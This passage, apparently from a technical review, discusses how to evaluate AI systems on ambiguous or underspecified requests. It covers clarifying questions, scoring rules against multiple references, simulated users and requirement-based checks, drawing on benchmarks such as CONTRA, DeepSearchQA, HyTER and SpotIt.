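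All six models solved more tasks when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full report, whereas Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54% as many. Real incomplete reports include code and error messages more often than these summaries do, so asking probably helps less in practice.

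In this experiment, the prompt told the models that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them. A second experiment gave the models a mixture of full reports and summaries and let them decide whether to ask. With the strongest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 3% of the full reports and failed to ask on 18% of the summaries. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full reports and failed to ask on 6% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama would have looked like the best of the three if the test had included only summaries, so an evaluator who wants to measure how well models decide when to ask needs to include clear requests too.

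Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, looked at which questions help. They sorted questions into three groups:

- answerable: the full report has the information and the shortened one doesn't
- redundant: the shortened report already has the information
- unanswerable: even the full report lacks it

They then trained a small model, Clariti, to ask useful questions and pass the answers to a separate coding agent. On 250 shortened reports, the results were:

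| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks, so the main result is that Clariti did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions. Clariti closed 75% of the gap between the scores with the shortened and full reports (14.4 of 19.2 points). The paper describes Clariti's score as 88% of the score with the full report, which makes the gain look larger because the agent reached 54% of that score without asking anything.

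A version of Clariti trained without a reward for answerable questions solved 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than when no questions were asked. Asking also can't fix an overspecified test if the user doesn't know the detail the test requires.

### Scoring the questions

The final answer alone doesn't show whether the questions were any good, since a system could ask about everything and eventually learn what it needs. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) therefore stores the questions that a system ought to ask about each incomplete programming task. An evaluator can then compute

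- precision = useful questions asked / all questions asked
- recall = stored questions covered / all stored questions.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 of these tasks and 80 fully specified ones, and allowed up to five questions per task. A question counted as useful only if it matched a stored question the system had not yet covered. Any question about a fully specified task lowered precision. *CONTRA* also reported a score that gives more credit for asking the important questions early.

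When prompted directly, GPT-5.5 had 59.3% precision but 15.1% recall, so it asked few questions and missed most of the important ones. An older method asks a question whenever programs written for the same request behave differently. With GPT-5-mini, this method had 37.4% recall but 13.6% precision, partly because programs can also differ when one has a bug.

The new method, CONTRA, first drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups' results clearly differ. With GPT-5.5, this raised recall to 36.7% but lowered precision to 50.2%.

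A list of stored questions has the same weakness as a single reference answer, because a sensible question that nobody thought to store counts as needless. The error rate in ARCS's first round shows how easily experts overlook such questions. CONTRA's comparison of programs suggests a partial check, since a question is probably worth asking if its possible answers lead to different behaviour. But the check also discards some good questions. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the GPT-5-mini version, recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%.

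A question can also be unnecessary because the system could have found the answer elsewhere. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, separates missing details that appear in the user's history from those that only the user knows. The systems tested asked for at most 44.3% of the details they could get only by asking, and 60% to 77% of their questions were necessary.

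To weigh correct answers against needless questions, an evaluator can put a price on each question. Suppose the manager values the right list of customers at 1 and each question costs c. Without asking, the data assistant does best by choosing reading A, which is right half the time. If it asks only whether "top" means revenue or orders and then assumes the calendar year, it is right 70% of the time. If it also asks about the year, it is always right. The expected values are

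- no questions: 0.5
- one question: 0.7 − c
- two questions: 1 − 2c.

The assistant should ask both questions if c is below 0.25 and neither if it is above. Asking only one is never best. An assistant that judges questions one at a time would wrongly ask neither when c is between 0.20 and 0.25, because the first question is worth asking only if the second follows.

The form of a clarifying question also affects how much effort it requires from users. Hu and colleagues estimated this effort from the amount of text users had to read and write. With o4-mini, free conversation produced 43.7% correct queries at an effort of 34. Offering a set of choices for each ambiguous phrase produced 42.4% at an effort of 18. Listing complete readings of the whole question did worse on both measures, with 28.9% and 39, probably because the number of readings multiplies, as it did in the question about revenue.

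### One intent or any intent

If a system answers without asking, the evaluator has to decide which readings to accept. Baan and colleagues compared two rules on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA. One-intent scoring accepts only the answer to one annotated reading, picked at random, while any-intent scoring accepts the answer to any of them. For "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", the answer is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. A model that answers "Merry Clayton" is always marked correct under any-intent scoring, but only half the time under one-intent scoring.

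| Model | Original question, one intent | Original question, any intent | Rewritten question, one intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3% | 59.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 52.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 43.2% | 33.7% |

The choice of rule changes Gemini's score by 16.5 points. Both rules give the same score on questions with only one reading, so the difference on ambiguous questions alone is close to 30 points.

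The case for one-intent scoring is that the user wanted one particular thing. Someone who needs the name of the singer on the tour gets no help from the name of the singer on the recording, and may not notice the mistake if the system doesn't state its interpretation. Supporters of any-intent scoring can argue that the system had no way to determine which one the user meant, and that a user who can see its interpretation can ask again.

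Which rule is fairer depends mainly on whether the system could ask for clarification. Any-intent scoring comes closer to measuring whether an answer is valid when the system couldn't ask. If it could, one-intent scoring makes more sense, because any-intent scoring gives a lucky guess as much credit as a good question. It's better to report both scores, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much asking would help. Qwen3 8B gains 10 points from any-intent scoring but less than one point from a rewritten question. It apparently can answer one reading of the question but not the others, so clarification would rarely help.

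One-intent scoring also depends on how the evaluator picks the intent. In the customer example, if the evaluator picks uniformly among the four readings, an assistant that always uses A and one that always uses D both have an expected score of 0.25. If the evaluator picks each reading as often as analysts do, the expected scores are 0.50 for the assistant that uses A and 0.10 for the one that uses D. Baan and colleagues picked uniformly, which gives an obscure reading the same weight as the obvious one.

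Baan and colleagues then let the models ask for clarification. Their method, *belief-augmented generation*, gives a model ten of its own answers to the question and has it decide whether to answer, ask or decline. This raised Gemini's one-intent accuracy from 59.1% to between 66.0% and 67.9%, depending on the prompt. A prompt that mentioned the three options but left out the ten answers reached 66.0%, so much of the gain came from mentioning the options. The accuracy also excludes questions the model declined, so it can rise without any clarification. Evaluators should therefore report the share of declined questions next to it.

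### Simulated users who reveal too much or too little

All these results depend on a simulated user that answers only what the system asks. In an early version of ARCS, the simulated user often revealed the meaning of phrases that the system had not asked about. Hu and colleagues fixed this by having a model first identify which ambiguous phrases the question is about, then write a reply using only the information about those phrases.

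Baan and colleagues checked whether their simulated user leaked the reference answer. Its replies contained the answer after 1.7% of clarifying questions, but in most of those cases the question had already mentioned it. True leaks followed 0.7% of questions, too few to explain the gains.

Their simulated user was sometimes too unhelpful instead. When a model asked which detective's dog the question about Midsomer Murders referred to, the simulated user replied "I don't know" because the intended question was about the dog's breed. A real person would probably have explained that. About 5% of replies were exactly "I don't know", and some of them may have hidden the benefit of a reasonable question.

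A simulated user can also know things that a real one would not. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user had the developers' discussion of the bug and the names of the files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks in which it obtained file names and 37.9% of the others. The two groups contain different tasks, so the file names may not explain the whole difference. Still, many people who report a bug could not have supplied those names. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) warns that such knowledge could make simulated users unnaturally cooperative and inflate a system's score.

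Some benchmarks limit what the simulated user can do. *ClarEval* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed script based on intents that people annotated. This makes the replies repeatable, though a script may handle unexpected questions badly. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps a language model but publishes the simulator and gives every system the same opening request. Its researchers also reviewed each opening request by hand and changed 13% of them.

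The most direct way to check simulated users is to compare them with real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) did this with 909 real conversations between people and language models. Its evaluations with a basic simulated user correlated with human judgments at 0.61. Giving each simulated user a profile of a person's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation to 0.77. An evaluator without real users can at least ask the simulated user a useless question, such as "Anything else?", and see whether the reply reveals the hidden intent. If it does, a high score is weak evidence that the system asks good questions.

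## Collecting several references or listing the acceptable answers

An evaluator who wants to keep the request's original wording can store several acceptable answers, either by having several people respond independently or by listing every valid answer. Independent responses show how common each answer is but may miss rare ones. Ten analysts asked for the "top five customers last year" might all miss the option of ranking by number of orders in the financial year. One analyst could list all four readings, but wouldn't learn that half of their colleagues prefer to rank by calendar-year revenue.

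### Sampling answers from several people

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with questions about everyday life, such as what schoolchildren usually eat as a snack, in 33 combinations of language and region. Many of these questions have no single correct answer. For each of the 17 new combinations, the organisers recruited five people who had spent at least half their lives in the region. Each person could give up to three short answers based on their own background, working independently and without search engines or language models.

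The organisers then grouped the answers, merging "apple" with "apples" but keeping "fruit" and "mango" apart. They discarded answers that did not address the question, such as "noodles" for a question about a fruit. Annotators also added synonyms to each group. Grouping matters because five wordings of one answer add little coverage.

To get answers that differ in substance, an evaluator can tell people to respond as if they could not ask for clarification, and to note how they interpreted the request. It also helps not to show them an example answer, because analysts who have just seen a query that ranks customers by revenue, for instance, will probably rank by revenue too.

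### Listing the valid set

Listing works well when the answers are facts that someone can look up. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 900 research questions for AI systems that search the web. The answer to many of them is a complete list of the items that meet some conditions, such as the US states whose road fatality rate stayed below a certain level for at least two consecutive years. Expert annotators wrote the questions and answers, and three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the stored answer. If a reviewer's answer differed, the team decided whether the stored answer needed updating, the reviewer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous.

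Gupta and colleagues removed the ambiguous questions. An evaluator who wants to keep them can use the same procedure and store a separate answer for each reading.

A database can also supply the list. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) generated 19,137 questions from YAGO, a carefully filtered collection of facts. About a third have more than one answer. For "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?", the list contains Argentina, Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. This is much cheaper than paying researchers, but the list leaves out any answer missing from the database. Messi also played for Barcelona's reserve team, Barcelona B, but a model loses points for mentioning it.

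Both methods need a rule for disputed answers, especially when there are many references. If each reference has a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong one. A reasonable rule is to admit a disputed answer if two of three reviewers accept it without knowing who wrote it. The reviewers should judge whether the answer is correct under a reasonable reading of the request, not whether they would have given it. For example, an analyst who always ranks customers by revenue should still accept a correct list ranked by number of orders.

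### Rules for scoring against several answers

The same references can produce very different scores, depending on how the evaluator combines them:

| Rule | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of | 1 if the output matches any reference | Giving one valid answer |
| Best match | Similarity to the closest reference | Being close to one person's answer |
| Average match | Mean similarity to all references | Resembling what most people wrote |
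| Pooled overlap | Share of the output's parts that occur in some reference | Using parts that people used, even from different answers |
| All of (exact set) | 1 if the output contains every listed item and nothing else | Being complete and making no mistakes |
| Precision and recall | Share of the output's items that are correct, and share of the listed items it contains | Being partly complete |

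The first four rules treat the references as alternatives. Suppose three analysts give these lists of top customers:

- Reading A (revenue, calendar year): Acme, Birch, Cole, Dunn, Ellis
- Reading B (revenue, financial year): Acme, Birch, Cole, Frost, Gray
- Reading C (orders, calendar year): Acme, Birch, Dunn, Frost, Hale

One assistant returns list A. Another returns Acme, Birch, Cole, Dunn and Frost, which are not the top five under any reading. If similarity is the share of customers that two lists have in common, the scores are:

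| Rule | List A | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of | 1 | 0 |
| Best match | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average match | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Pooled overlap | 1 | 1 |

List A has all five customers in common with the first reference but only three with each of the others, so its average is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73. Lists B and C would get the same score. The mixed list has four customers in common with each reference, so its average is 0.8. Averaging therefore lowers a perfect answer's score because the analysts disagree, and ranks a wrong answer above it.

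Pooled overlap gives both lists the same score because every customer in the mixed list appears in some reference. BLEU also pools its references, but it checks longer sequences as well as single words. If each name counts as a word, BLEU gives the mixed list 0.76 and list A 1. Checking longer sequences therefore lowers the scores of some mixed lists, but this one still gets most of the full score even though it is wrong.

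The last two rules are for requests for several items. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Which US states border Maine?", to which a system answers "New Hampshire and Vermont". Only New Hampshire is correct, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. F1, counted in items instead of words, is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. The exact-set score is 0.

Exact-set scoring is hard to pass by guessing. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a test of knowledge about Malaysian culture. In one type of question, the model must select all the true statements from a list. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. But a model that judges three of the four statements correctly gets the same score as one that judges none correctly.

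On DeepSearchQA, the best system had an average F1 of 81.9 but gave the exact set of answers on only 66.1% of the questions. The choice of scoring rule also affected the ranking. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort gave the exact set more often than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (59.4% against 56.6%) but had a lower F1 (73.2 against 76.9). The difference in exact matches is within the margin of error, but it's still safer to report both scores.

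An evaluator has to record whether the stored answers are alternatives or parts of one answer. "Inter Miami" alone should not get full marks for the question about Messi's teams, but a system asked to name one desert animal should not have to name them all. Some requests involve both. A request for the top five customers can have several readings, each with its own list, so the evaluator can compare the output with each list separately and keep the best score.

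Accepting any one of several answers can also reward hedging. A system asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra or Sydney", which contains the right answer. Gupta and colleagues mark such responses as failures. But when a request is ambiguous, it is helpful to give two answers and explain which reading each one fits, so evaluators should treat the two cases differently.

### How many references are enough

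Suppose the evaluator samples n analysts and accepts any of their lists. A perfect assistant that varies as analysts do picks a reading with probability p, and none of the n analysts picked that reading with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its expected score is therefore

Σ p × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over the four readings and their probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The table also shows assistants that always use the most common reading (A) or the rarest (D).

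| References | Varies as analysts do | Always reading A | Always reading D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Ten references are enough to give the varying assistant most of the credit it deserves, but not to compare systems fairly. The gap between the assistant that always uses A and the one that always uses D grows from 0.40 with one reference to 0.56 with two, and is still 0.35 with ten, although both are always correct. Adding a few references mostly helps systems that use common readings.

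Sampling is also inefficient here. Ten analysts have only about an even chance of producing all four readings, and the evaluator would need 29 analysts to have a 95% chance of including D. Someone who lists the readings needs only four references. If the evaluator averages the matches instead of accepting any one of them, the varying assistant's expected score stays at 0.34 however many references there are, so adding references makes the score more precise without reducing the bias.

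Returns from adding references diminish much earlier when many of the acceptable answers are rare. In text correction, a perfect system would still score only about 0.5 with 20 references, and Choshen and Abend estimated that a 21st would add just 0.004. If one person in a thousand would write a particular correction, it takes about 700 references to have an even chance of including it.

An evaluator usually doesn't know the probabilities in advance but can estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates the chance that the next person will give a new answer by dividing the number of answers that occur exactly once by the number of people who answered. If ten analysts produce three different lists and only one list occurs once, that chance is about 10%. For the sentence about relatives and disease in Choshen and Abend's study, 50 people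 wrote 44 different corrections, so at least 38 corrections occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next person would write a new one is therefore at least 76%, and collecting a few more references would help very little.

### Summaries and the choice of references

Summaries also vary a lot, because people disagree about what to include as well as how to say it. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, studied how much this affects rankings of summarisation systems. They used three datasets with several human summaries per text:

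| Dataset | Texts | Human summaries per text | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 20 |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 4 |
| DUC2004 | 489 news articles | usually 4 | 4 |

They picked a random human summary of each text as the reference, then scored and ranked all the systems. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings would average 0.

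On SummEval, the average tau was only 0.38 for BLEU, which means that two random sets of references put about 31% of system pairs in opposite orders. Some pairs of BLEU rankings had a negative correlation. The average was 0.62 for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to compare meaning, had higher averages of 0.79 and 0.86.

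The other datasets gave mixed results. BLEURT was just as stable on GUMSum, but BERTScore fell to 0.17. On DUC2004, even ROUGE-L reached 0.99, possibly because those summaries have at most 75 characters and can't vary much. With four systems there are only six pairs to compare, so the SummEval results are more informative.

More references made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE with the best-match rule needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references was more stable than taking the best match, because an average depends less on any single reference. But a stable rule can still be unfair, as in the customer example, where averaging would favour the wrong list every time.

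Casola and colleagues also scored each human summary against the others for the same text. Average ROUGE-L scores were between 25 and 29 out of 100 on the three datasets, so a good summary can get a very low score. For GUMSum, three students rated summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and generally rated the language models' summaries higher than the human ones.

That makes similarity to a human summary a questionable goal for current models. Adding references raised the metrics' correlation with human ratings on SummEval, where the ratings covered only older systems. On GUMSum, where the ratings covered language models, adding references had no effect or slightly lowered the correlation. *References Matter* still recommends larger and more varied sets of references, but warns against replacing human writers with language models, whose summaries are more alike.

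### Encoding billions of translations

Annotators can list alternatives for parts of an answer and let software combine them into complete answers. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) did this for translations into English in *HyTER*. In their example, an annotator translating the Spanish for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi" enters five terms for the office, such as "premier" and "head of government", and two forms of the name. The office can be phrased as "the Italian premier" or "the premier of Italy", and there are three ways to place the name before or after it. These choices give 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 translations.

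Dreyer and Marcu built such networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, using three methods. In the first, native speakers of Arabic or Chinese translated the original sentence. In the second, native English speakers started from the best available human translation. In the third, annotators also saw three more translations for ideas. For Chinese, a typical network had about 100,000 translations with the first method, 170 million with the second and 7.8 billion with the third. Showing people other answers therefore helps in listing the valid answers, but it would spoil a sample meant to show how often people choose each one.

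The HyTER metric finds the translation in the network that is closest to a system's output, counts the word changes needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the length of that translation. A perfect output should score 0. Dreyer and Marcu ranked five translation systems with HyTER and got the same order as human raters, but they did not get that order with BLEU or two other metrics.

Even these networks were incomplete. Independent human translations still differed from the closest path by an average of 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences were minor, such as an optional "the", "that" instead of the network's "this", or a different spelling. Adding a third annotator's network changed the distances by no more than 1%, so more annotators would probably not have eliminated the differences. Some combinations in the networks were also not good English. Because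 each annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence, the method suits a small test set that many systems will use for years.

### When a similar answer is wrong

Many acceptable answers missing from a list differ only slightly from one that is on it. For SemEval-2026 Task 7, Ousidhoum and colleagues kept exact match and tried to remove only differences that don't affect the meaning. Depending on the language, they reduced words to their basic form or deleted accents. They decided against accepting any answer that was similar enough, because similar answers aren't always equally correct. In a question about a typical breakfast, "croissant" is close in meaning to "cake" or "bread", but only one of them may be what people in a region eat.

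This rule can also mark correct answers wrong. One of the competing teams had people grade its Persian answers and found that the automatic scores were 18 points too low. Persian words take many forms, and the software that reduces them to a basic form evidently missed some. The stored answers may also be incomplete. If each speaker has a 10% chance of mentioning a certain snack, five speakers will all leave it out 59% of the time. A language model that decides which answers match can help with word forms, but it needs instructions about which differences matter.

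El Hamdani and colleagues avoided the matching problem by restricting what the model could write. At each step, their software allowed only words that continued a name on a list of possible answers, so the model had to write "Paris Saint-Germain FC" rather than "PSG". This raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from the list itself, which may have helped the model find more specific answers. For example, when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the unrestricted model answered "marble", while the restricted one gave the stored answer, "Tuckahoe marble".

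### Adding valid answers during an evaluation

However carefully people prepare a list, systems will produce valid answers that aren't on it. The evaluator can add these answers as follows:

1. Save every system's outputs and collect the ones that match no stored answer.
2. Merge duplicates and hide which system produced each output.
3. Have reviewers accept or reject them by the same rule as the original answers.
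4. Add the accepted answers and give the list a new version number.
5. Regrade all systems, including those from earlier evaluations, with the new list.

Reviewing rejected outputs and adding the valid answers to the list would be unfair if done for only one system. Suppose systems X and Y each give 80 valid answers to 100 questions, and the list recognises 60 from each. A developer reviews X's rejected outputs, finds the other 20 valid answers and adds them to the list. X now leads by 80 to 60, although the systems are equally good. Regrading Y with the longer list raises its score only where Y gave one of the added answers. If that happens five times, Y gets 65. The scores become equal only after someone also reviews Y's rejected outputs.

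The same problem arises when a new system is added later, because nobody has checked the valid answers that only it produces. The evaluator should review the new system's rejected outputs before publishing its score, then regrade the older systems if the review adds any answers to the list. If there are too many outputs to review, the evaluator can check an equal-sized random sample from each system to estimate how many valid answers are still missing from the list.

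Adding an answer to the list can only raise scores when any one answer is enough, but it can also lower them when the request asks for all the answers. Suppose the list has four teams for Messi. One system names those four, and another names those four and Barcelona B, a reserve team. The first system has an F1 of 1 and the second 0.89, but the scores swap if the evaluator adds Barcelona B to the list. It is therefore better to decide whether a reserve team counts before checking which system benefits.

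Evaluators also have to remove some answers from the list when facts change. Gupta and colleagues tied their questions to a date or a fixed source where they could, but websites still change or disappear, so they expect to need regular manual reviews. Scores from different years are comparable only if they come from the same version of the list.

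## Testing requirements instead of matching an answer

A bug may have hundreds of correct fixes, too many for an evaluator to list. The evaluator can instead check whether each output does what the request requires and ignore everything else. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) recommend this in a position paper on coding benchmarks. They want benchmark designers who keep a single reference solution to declare which of its behaviours are required and which are incidental.

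### From a request to a set of checks

1. List what the request states and what a competent person would infer from it.
2. Write a check for each requirement.
3. Mark what the request leaves open, and make sure no check depends on it.
4. Run the checks on several different correct solutions, which must all pass.
5. Run them on deliberately broken solutions, which must all fail.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a choice the reference happens to make can look like a requirement. In a useful exercise from the judges' prompt in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the judge sorts everything the tests require into what the request states, what convention or existing code establishes, and what is left open. For each open item, the judge then describes a reasonable correct fix that would fail the tests.

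For "List our top five customers last year", the checks might be:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Five customers | The list contains exactly five different customers from the database |
| "Top" | The declared measure is revenue or number of orders |
| "Last year" | The declared period is calendar year 2025 or the company's last financial year |
| A correct ranking | By the declared measure and period, no customer outside the list ranks above one in it |

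Any layout is acceptable, and so is either of two customers who tie for fifth place. The manager never asked how the customers were ranked or which dates were used, so it would be unfair to fail an assistant for leaving that out. The evaluator should ask for it in the prompt with a sentence such as "Say how you ranked the customers and which dates you used."

Suppose the assistant declares revenue and the calendar year, then returns Acme, Birch, Cole, Dunn and Frost. The last check fails because Ellis had more revenue than Frost. If the two had tied, the same list would pass without a second stored reference. Checking the list against the declaration also catches an error that comparing it with four stored lists would miss. An assistant might say that it ranked by revenue but return the customers with the most orders. That list matches a stored one, but the manager would think it showed the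 customers with the most revenue.

These checks don't measure whether the choice of reading was helpful. An assistant that always counts orders over the financial year would pass every time, although only one analyst in ten would read the request that way. A developer could train a system to pick whichever reading is easiest to compute. The evaluator can record how often each reading occurs and report that next to the pass rate.

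The evaluator still has to decide which measures are reasonable. If an assistant declares profit as its measure, the second check rejects it, perhaps wrongly. But there are far fewer plausible measures than possible outputs, so a person can review new measures.

### Trying the checks on correct and broken solutions

Most benchmarks confirm that the reference solution passes the tests, but other correct solutions may still fail. Suppose the tests reject one in five of the correct solutions that competent programmers would write. Three randomly chosen correct solutions would all pass about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and an evaluator would need 14 to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. Deliberately varying the solutions should reduce the number needed. For the customer request, the evaluator could write queries for all four readings, in different styles and with different extra columns.

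Programmers call deliberately broken copies of a solution *mutants*. The hidden tests in *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a benchmark about turning clinical rules into code, rejected all 1,955 of its mutants. Typical errors were writing ">" instead of "≥" at a cut-off and treating every month as 30 days long. But the same people chose the errors and the test cases, and aimed both at the same boundaries, so the paper concludes only that the tests cover the listed types of error.

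When a mutant passes, the tests may be weak, but *TestSuiteBench* (2026) also considers whether the specification omits the behaviour in question or contradicts the reference. If it does either, the evaluator should clarify the request before adding a test.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these steps to 110 tasks in which a coding agent adds a missing feature to a video game. It described each feature's required behaviour and mapped 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to the requirements they check. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, 819 failed a mapped test, so the 82 unmapped tests rarely changed a result.

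To find tests that were too strict, La and colleagues had one model attempt each task and another review the attempt. They also revised tests and instructions after reading failures from preliminary runs. They then ran every system again, so that no graded submission had influenced the tests.

Whether a test catches a failure depends on where it checks for the required behaviour. A test may confirm that a game calculates damage correctly even though the damage never appears on another player's screen. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed a test that runs the whole game, which in many tasks has several connected players.

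All the reference solutions passed, and the tests rejected 550 of 567 mutants (97%). La and colleagues call this rate an upper bound because they had used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests. Two experts then reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict. Both experts reviewed 30 of these and initially disagreed on three because the task description was ambiguous.

This is better validation than most benchmarks have, but the 195 submissions come from only 39 tasks. For the 43 tasks that no system solved, the reference is the only solution known to pass, so there is less evidence that their tests accept other designs.

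### Property tests and alternative programs

An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected output, while a *property test* checks a condition that should hold for every input by running the program on many generated ones. The ranking check above is such a condition. To test an assistant's query more thoroughly, the evaluator could generate small databases with tied customers, orders placed on 31 December, and two customers with the same name. A query that groups orders by name instead of customer number would work on the company's real data until two customers shared a name.

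A property can also be too weak. If the evaluator forgot to check that the list contains exactly five customers, an assistant could return every customer in the database. The ranking check would pass because no customer would be left outside the list.

Another method, which requires no expected outputs, is to run two programs on the same inputs and compare their behaviour. In a comparison using the tool PatchDiff, 29.6% of passing SWE-bench patches behaved differently from the developers' patch. But *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as wrong, and couldn't decide about most of them.

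Comparing a new program with several correct programs gives more information than comparing it with one. If the correct programs disagree on some input, the request probably doesn't specify what a program should do with that input. If they all agree and the new program differs, the new program probably has a bug.

The comparison should ignore whatever the request leaves open, such as names. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) examines a benchmark in which models write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system can behave. In 78 of 111 tasks, the benchmark's grader required at least one name that the task description never mentioned. The paper's own grader matches the output's variables to the reference's, then checks that each specification allows every behaviour the other allows. If it checked only that the reference allows everything the output does, a specification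 of a system that never does anything could pass.

When Bisharat and colleagues replaced the names in the tasks with random ones, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 10 points under the original grader, from 28% to 18%, but only about 3 points under the new one. Most of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from the original grader.

### Proving that two queries are equivalent

To catch wrong queries that pass execution match by chance, *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for other data on which a query and its reference give different results. Suppose one query returns all IDs above 1 and the other returns all IDs above 2. The tool starts with a table that has one row with an unknown ID, writes both results as logical formulas, and uses a solver to find an ID that makes the results differ, which here is 2. It then runs both queries on that table to confirm the difference.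 If no difference exists with one row per table, the tool tries two rows, and so on up to five.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to queries that had passed BIRD's usual check, drawn from ten systems. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The leading system, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and dropped from first place to third.

These systems may not be much worse than they seemed. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of CSC-SQL's mismatches and found that its query was the main problem in only 26%. In 10%, the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference was faulty. If the sample is typical, CSC-SQL's own errors explain only about 3 of the 12.5 points it lost. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the usual check with queries that were not equivalent to the reference. Only two of these cases were errors by the systems, while 31 had a faulty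 reference.

Proving equivalence doesn't help when a request has two readings. One BIRD question asks how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997, and then diagnosed with Behcet disease, did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while CSC-SQL's query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's data, but they would differ if one patient had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries reasonable, since someone might want either the hospital's workload or the number of people. Execution match accepted CSC-SQL's query only because the two counts happened to be the same, and the stricter method wrongly rejected it.

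An evaluator can solve this by storing a query for each reading and accepting any query equivalent to a stored one. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) saves work by keeping only readings that give different results on the current database. That is reasonable for answering a user's question today, but here it would discard one of the two readings, because both return 2.

The method could analyse about 95% of the BIRD queries but only 51% to 61% of those for the harder Spider 2.0, and a query it can't analyse keeps its original verdict. The databases it constructs can also be unrealistic. In one, a patient was born in the year 1000. *AskWise* (2026) mentions a successor, SpotIt+, that restricts the search with mined constraints, which may make the databases more realistic.

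### Checks written by language models

Writing these checks by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly ask models to do it. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 291 requirements from real Python projects. Each agent received a requirement, the project's code and a correct implementation, and had to write checks and test inputs. Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on the correct implementation, on one that violates the requirement, and on at least one that differs only in ways the requirement allows.

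| Model | Rejected the violation | Rejected an acceptable version | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead of GLM-5.3 if we count only the violations the checks caught, but the two are about equal if we also count false alarms.

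The false alarms are somewhat less serious than they look. Each "acceptable version" satisfies the requirement being tested but violates another requirement of the same feature, so a complete test suite should reject it anyway. On a subset of 100 requirements, the checks rejected the fully correct implementation in only 0% to 15% of cases.

The agents did much worse on that subset when Zhong and colleagues showed them the violating implementation instead, without saying whether it was correct. Their checks then rejected the correct implementation in 12% to 41% of cases. All four agents had instructions to follow the requirement rather than the code, but their checks often copied the code's behaviour. It therefore seems safer to have a model write its checks from the request before it sees any solution, then try them on several solutions.

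### Weak tests and unclear requests

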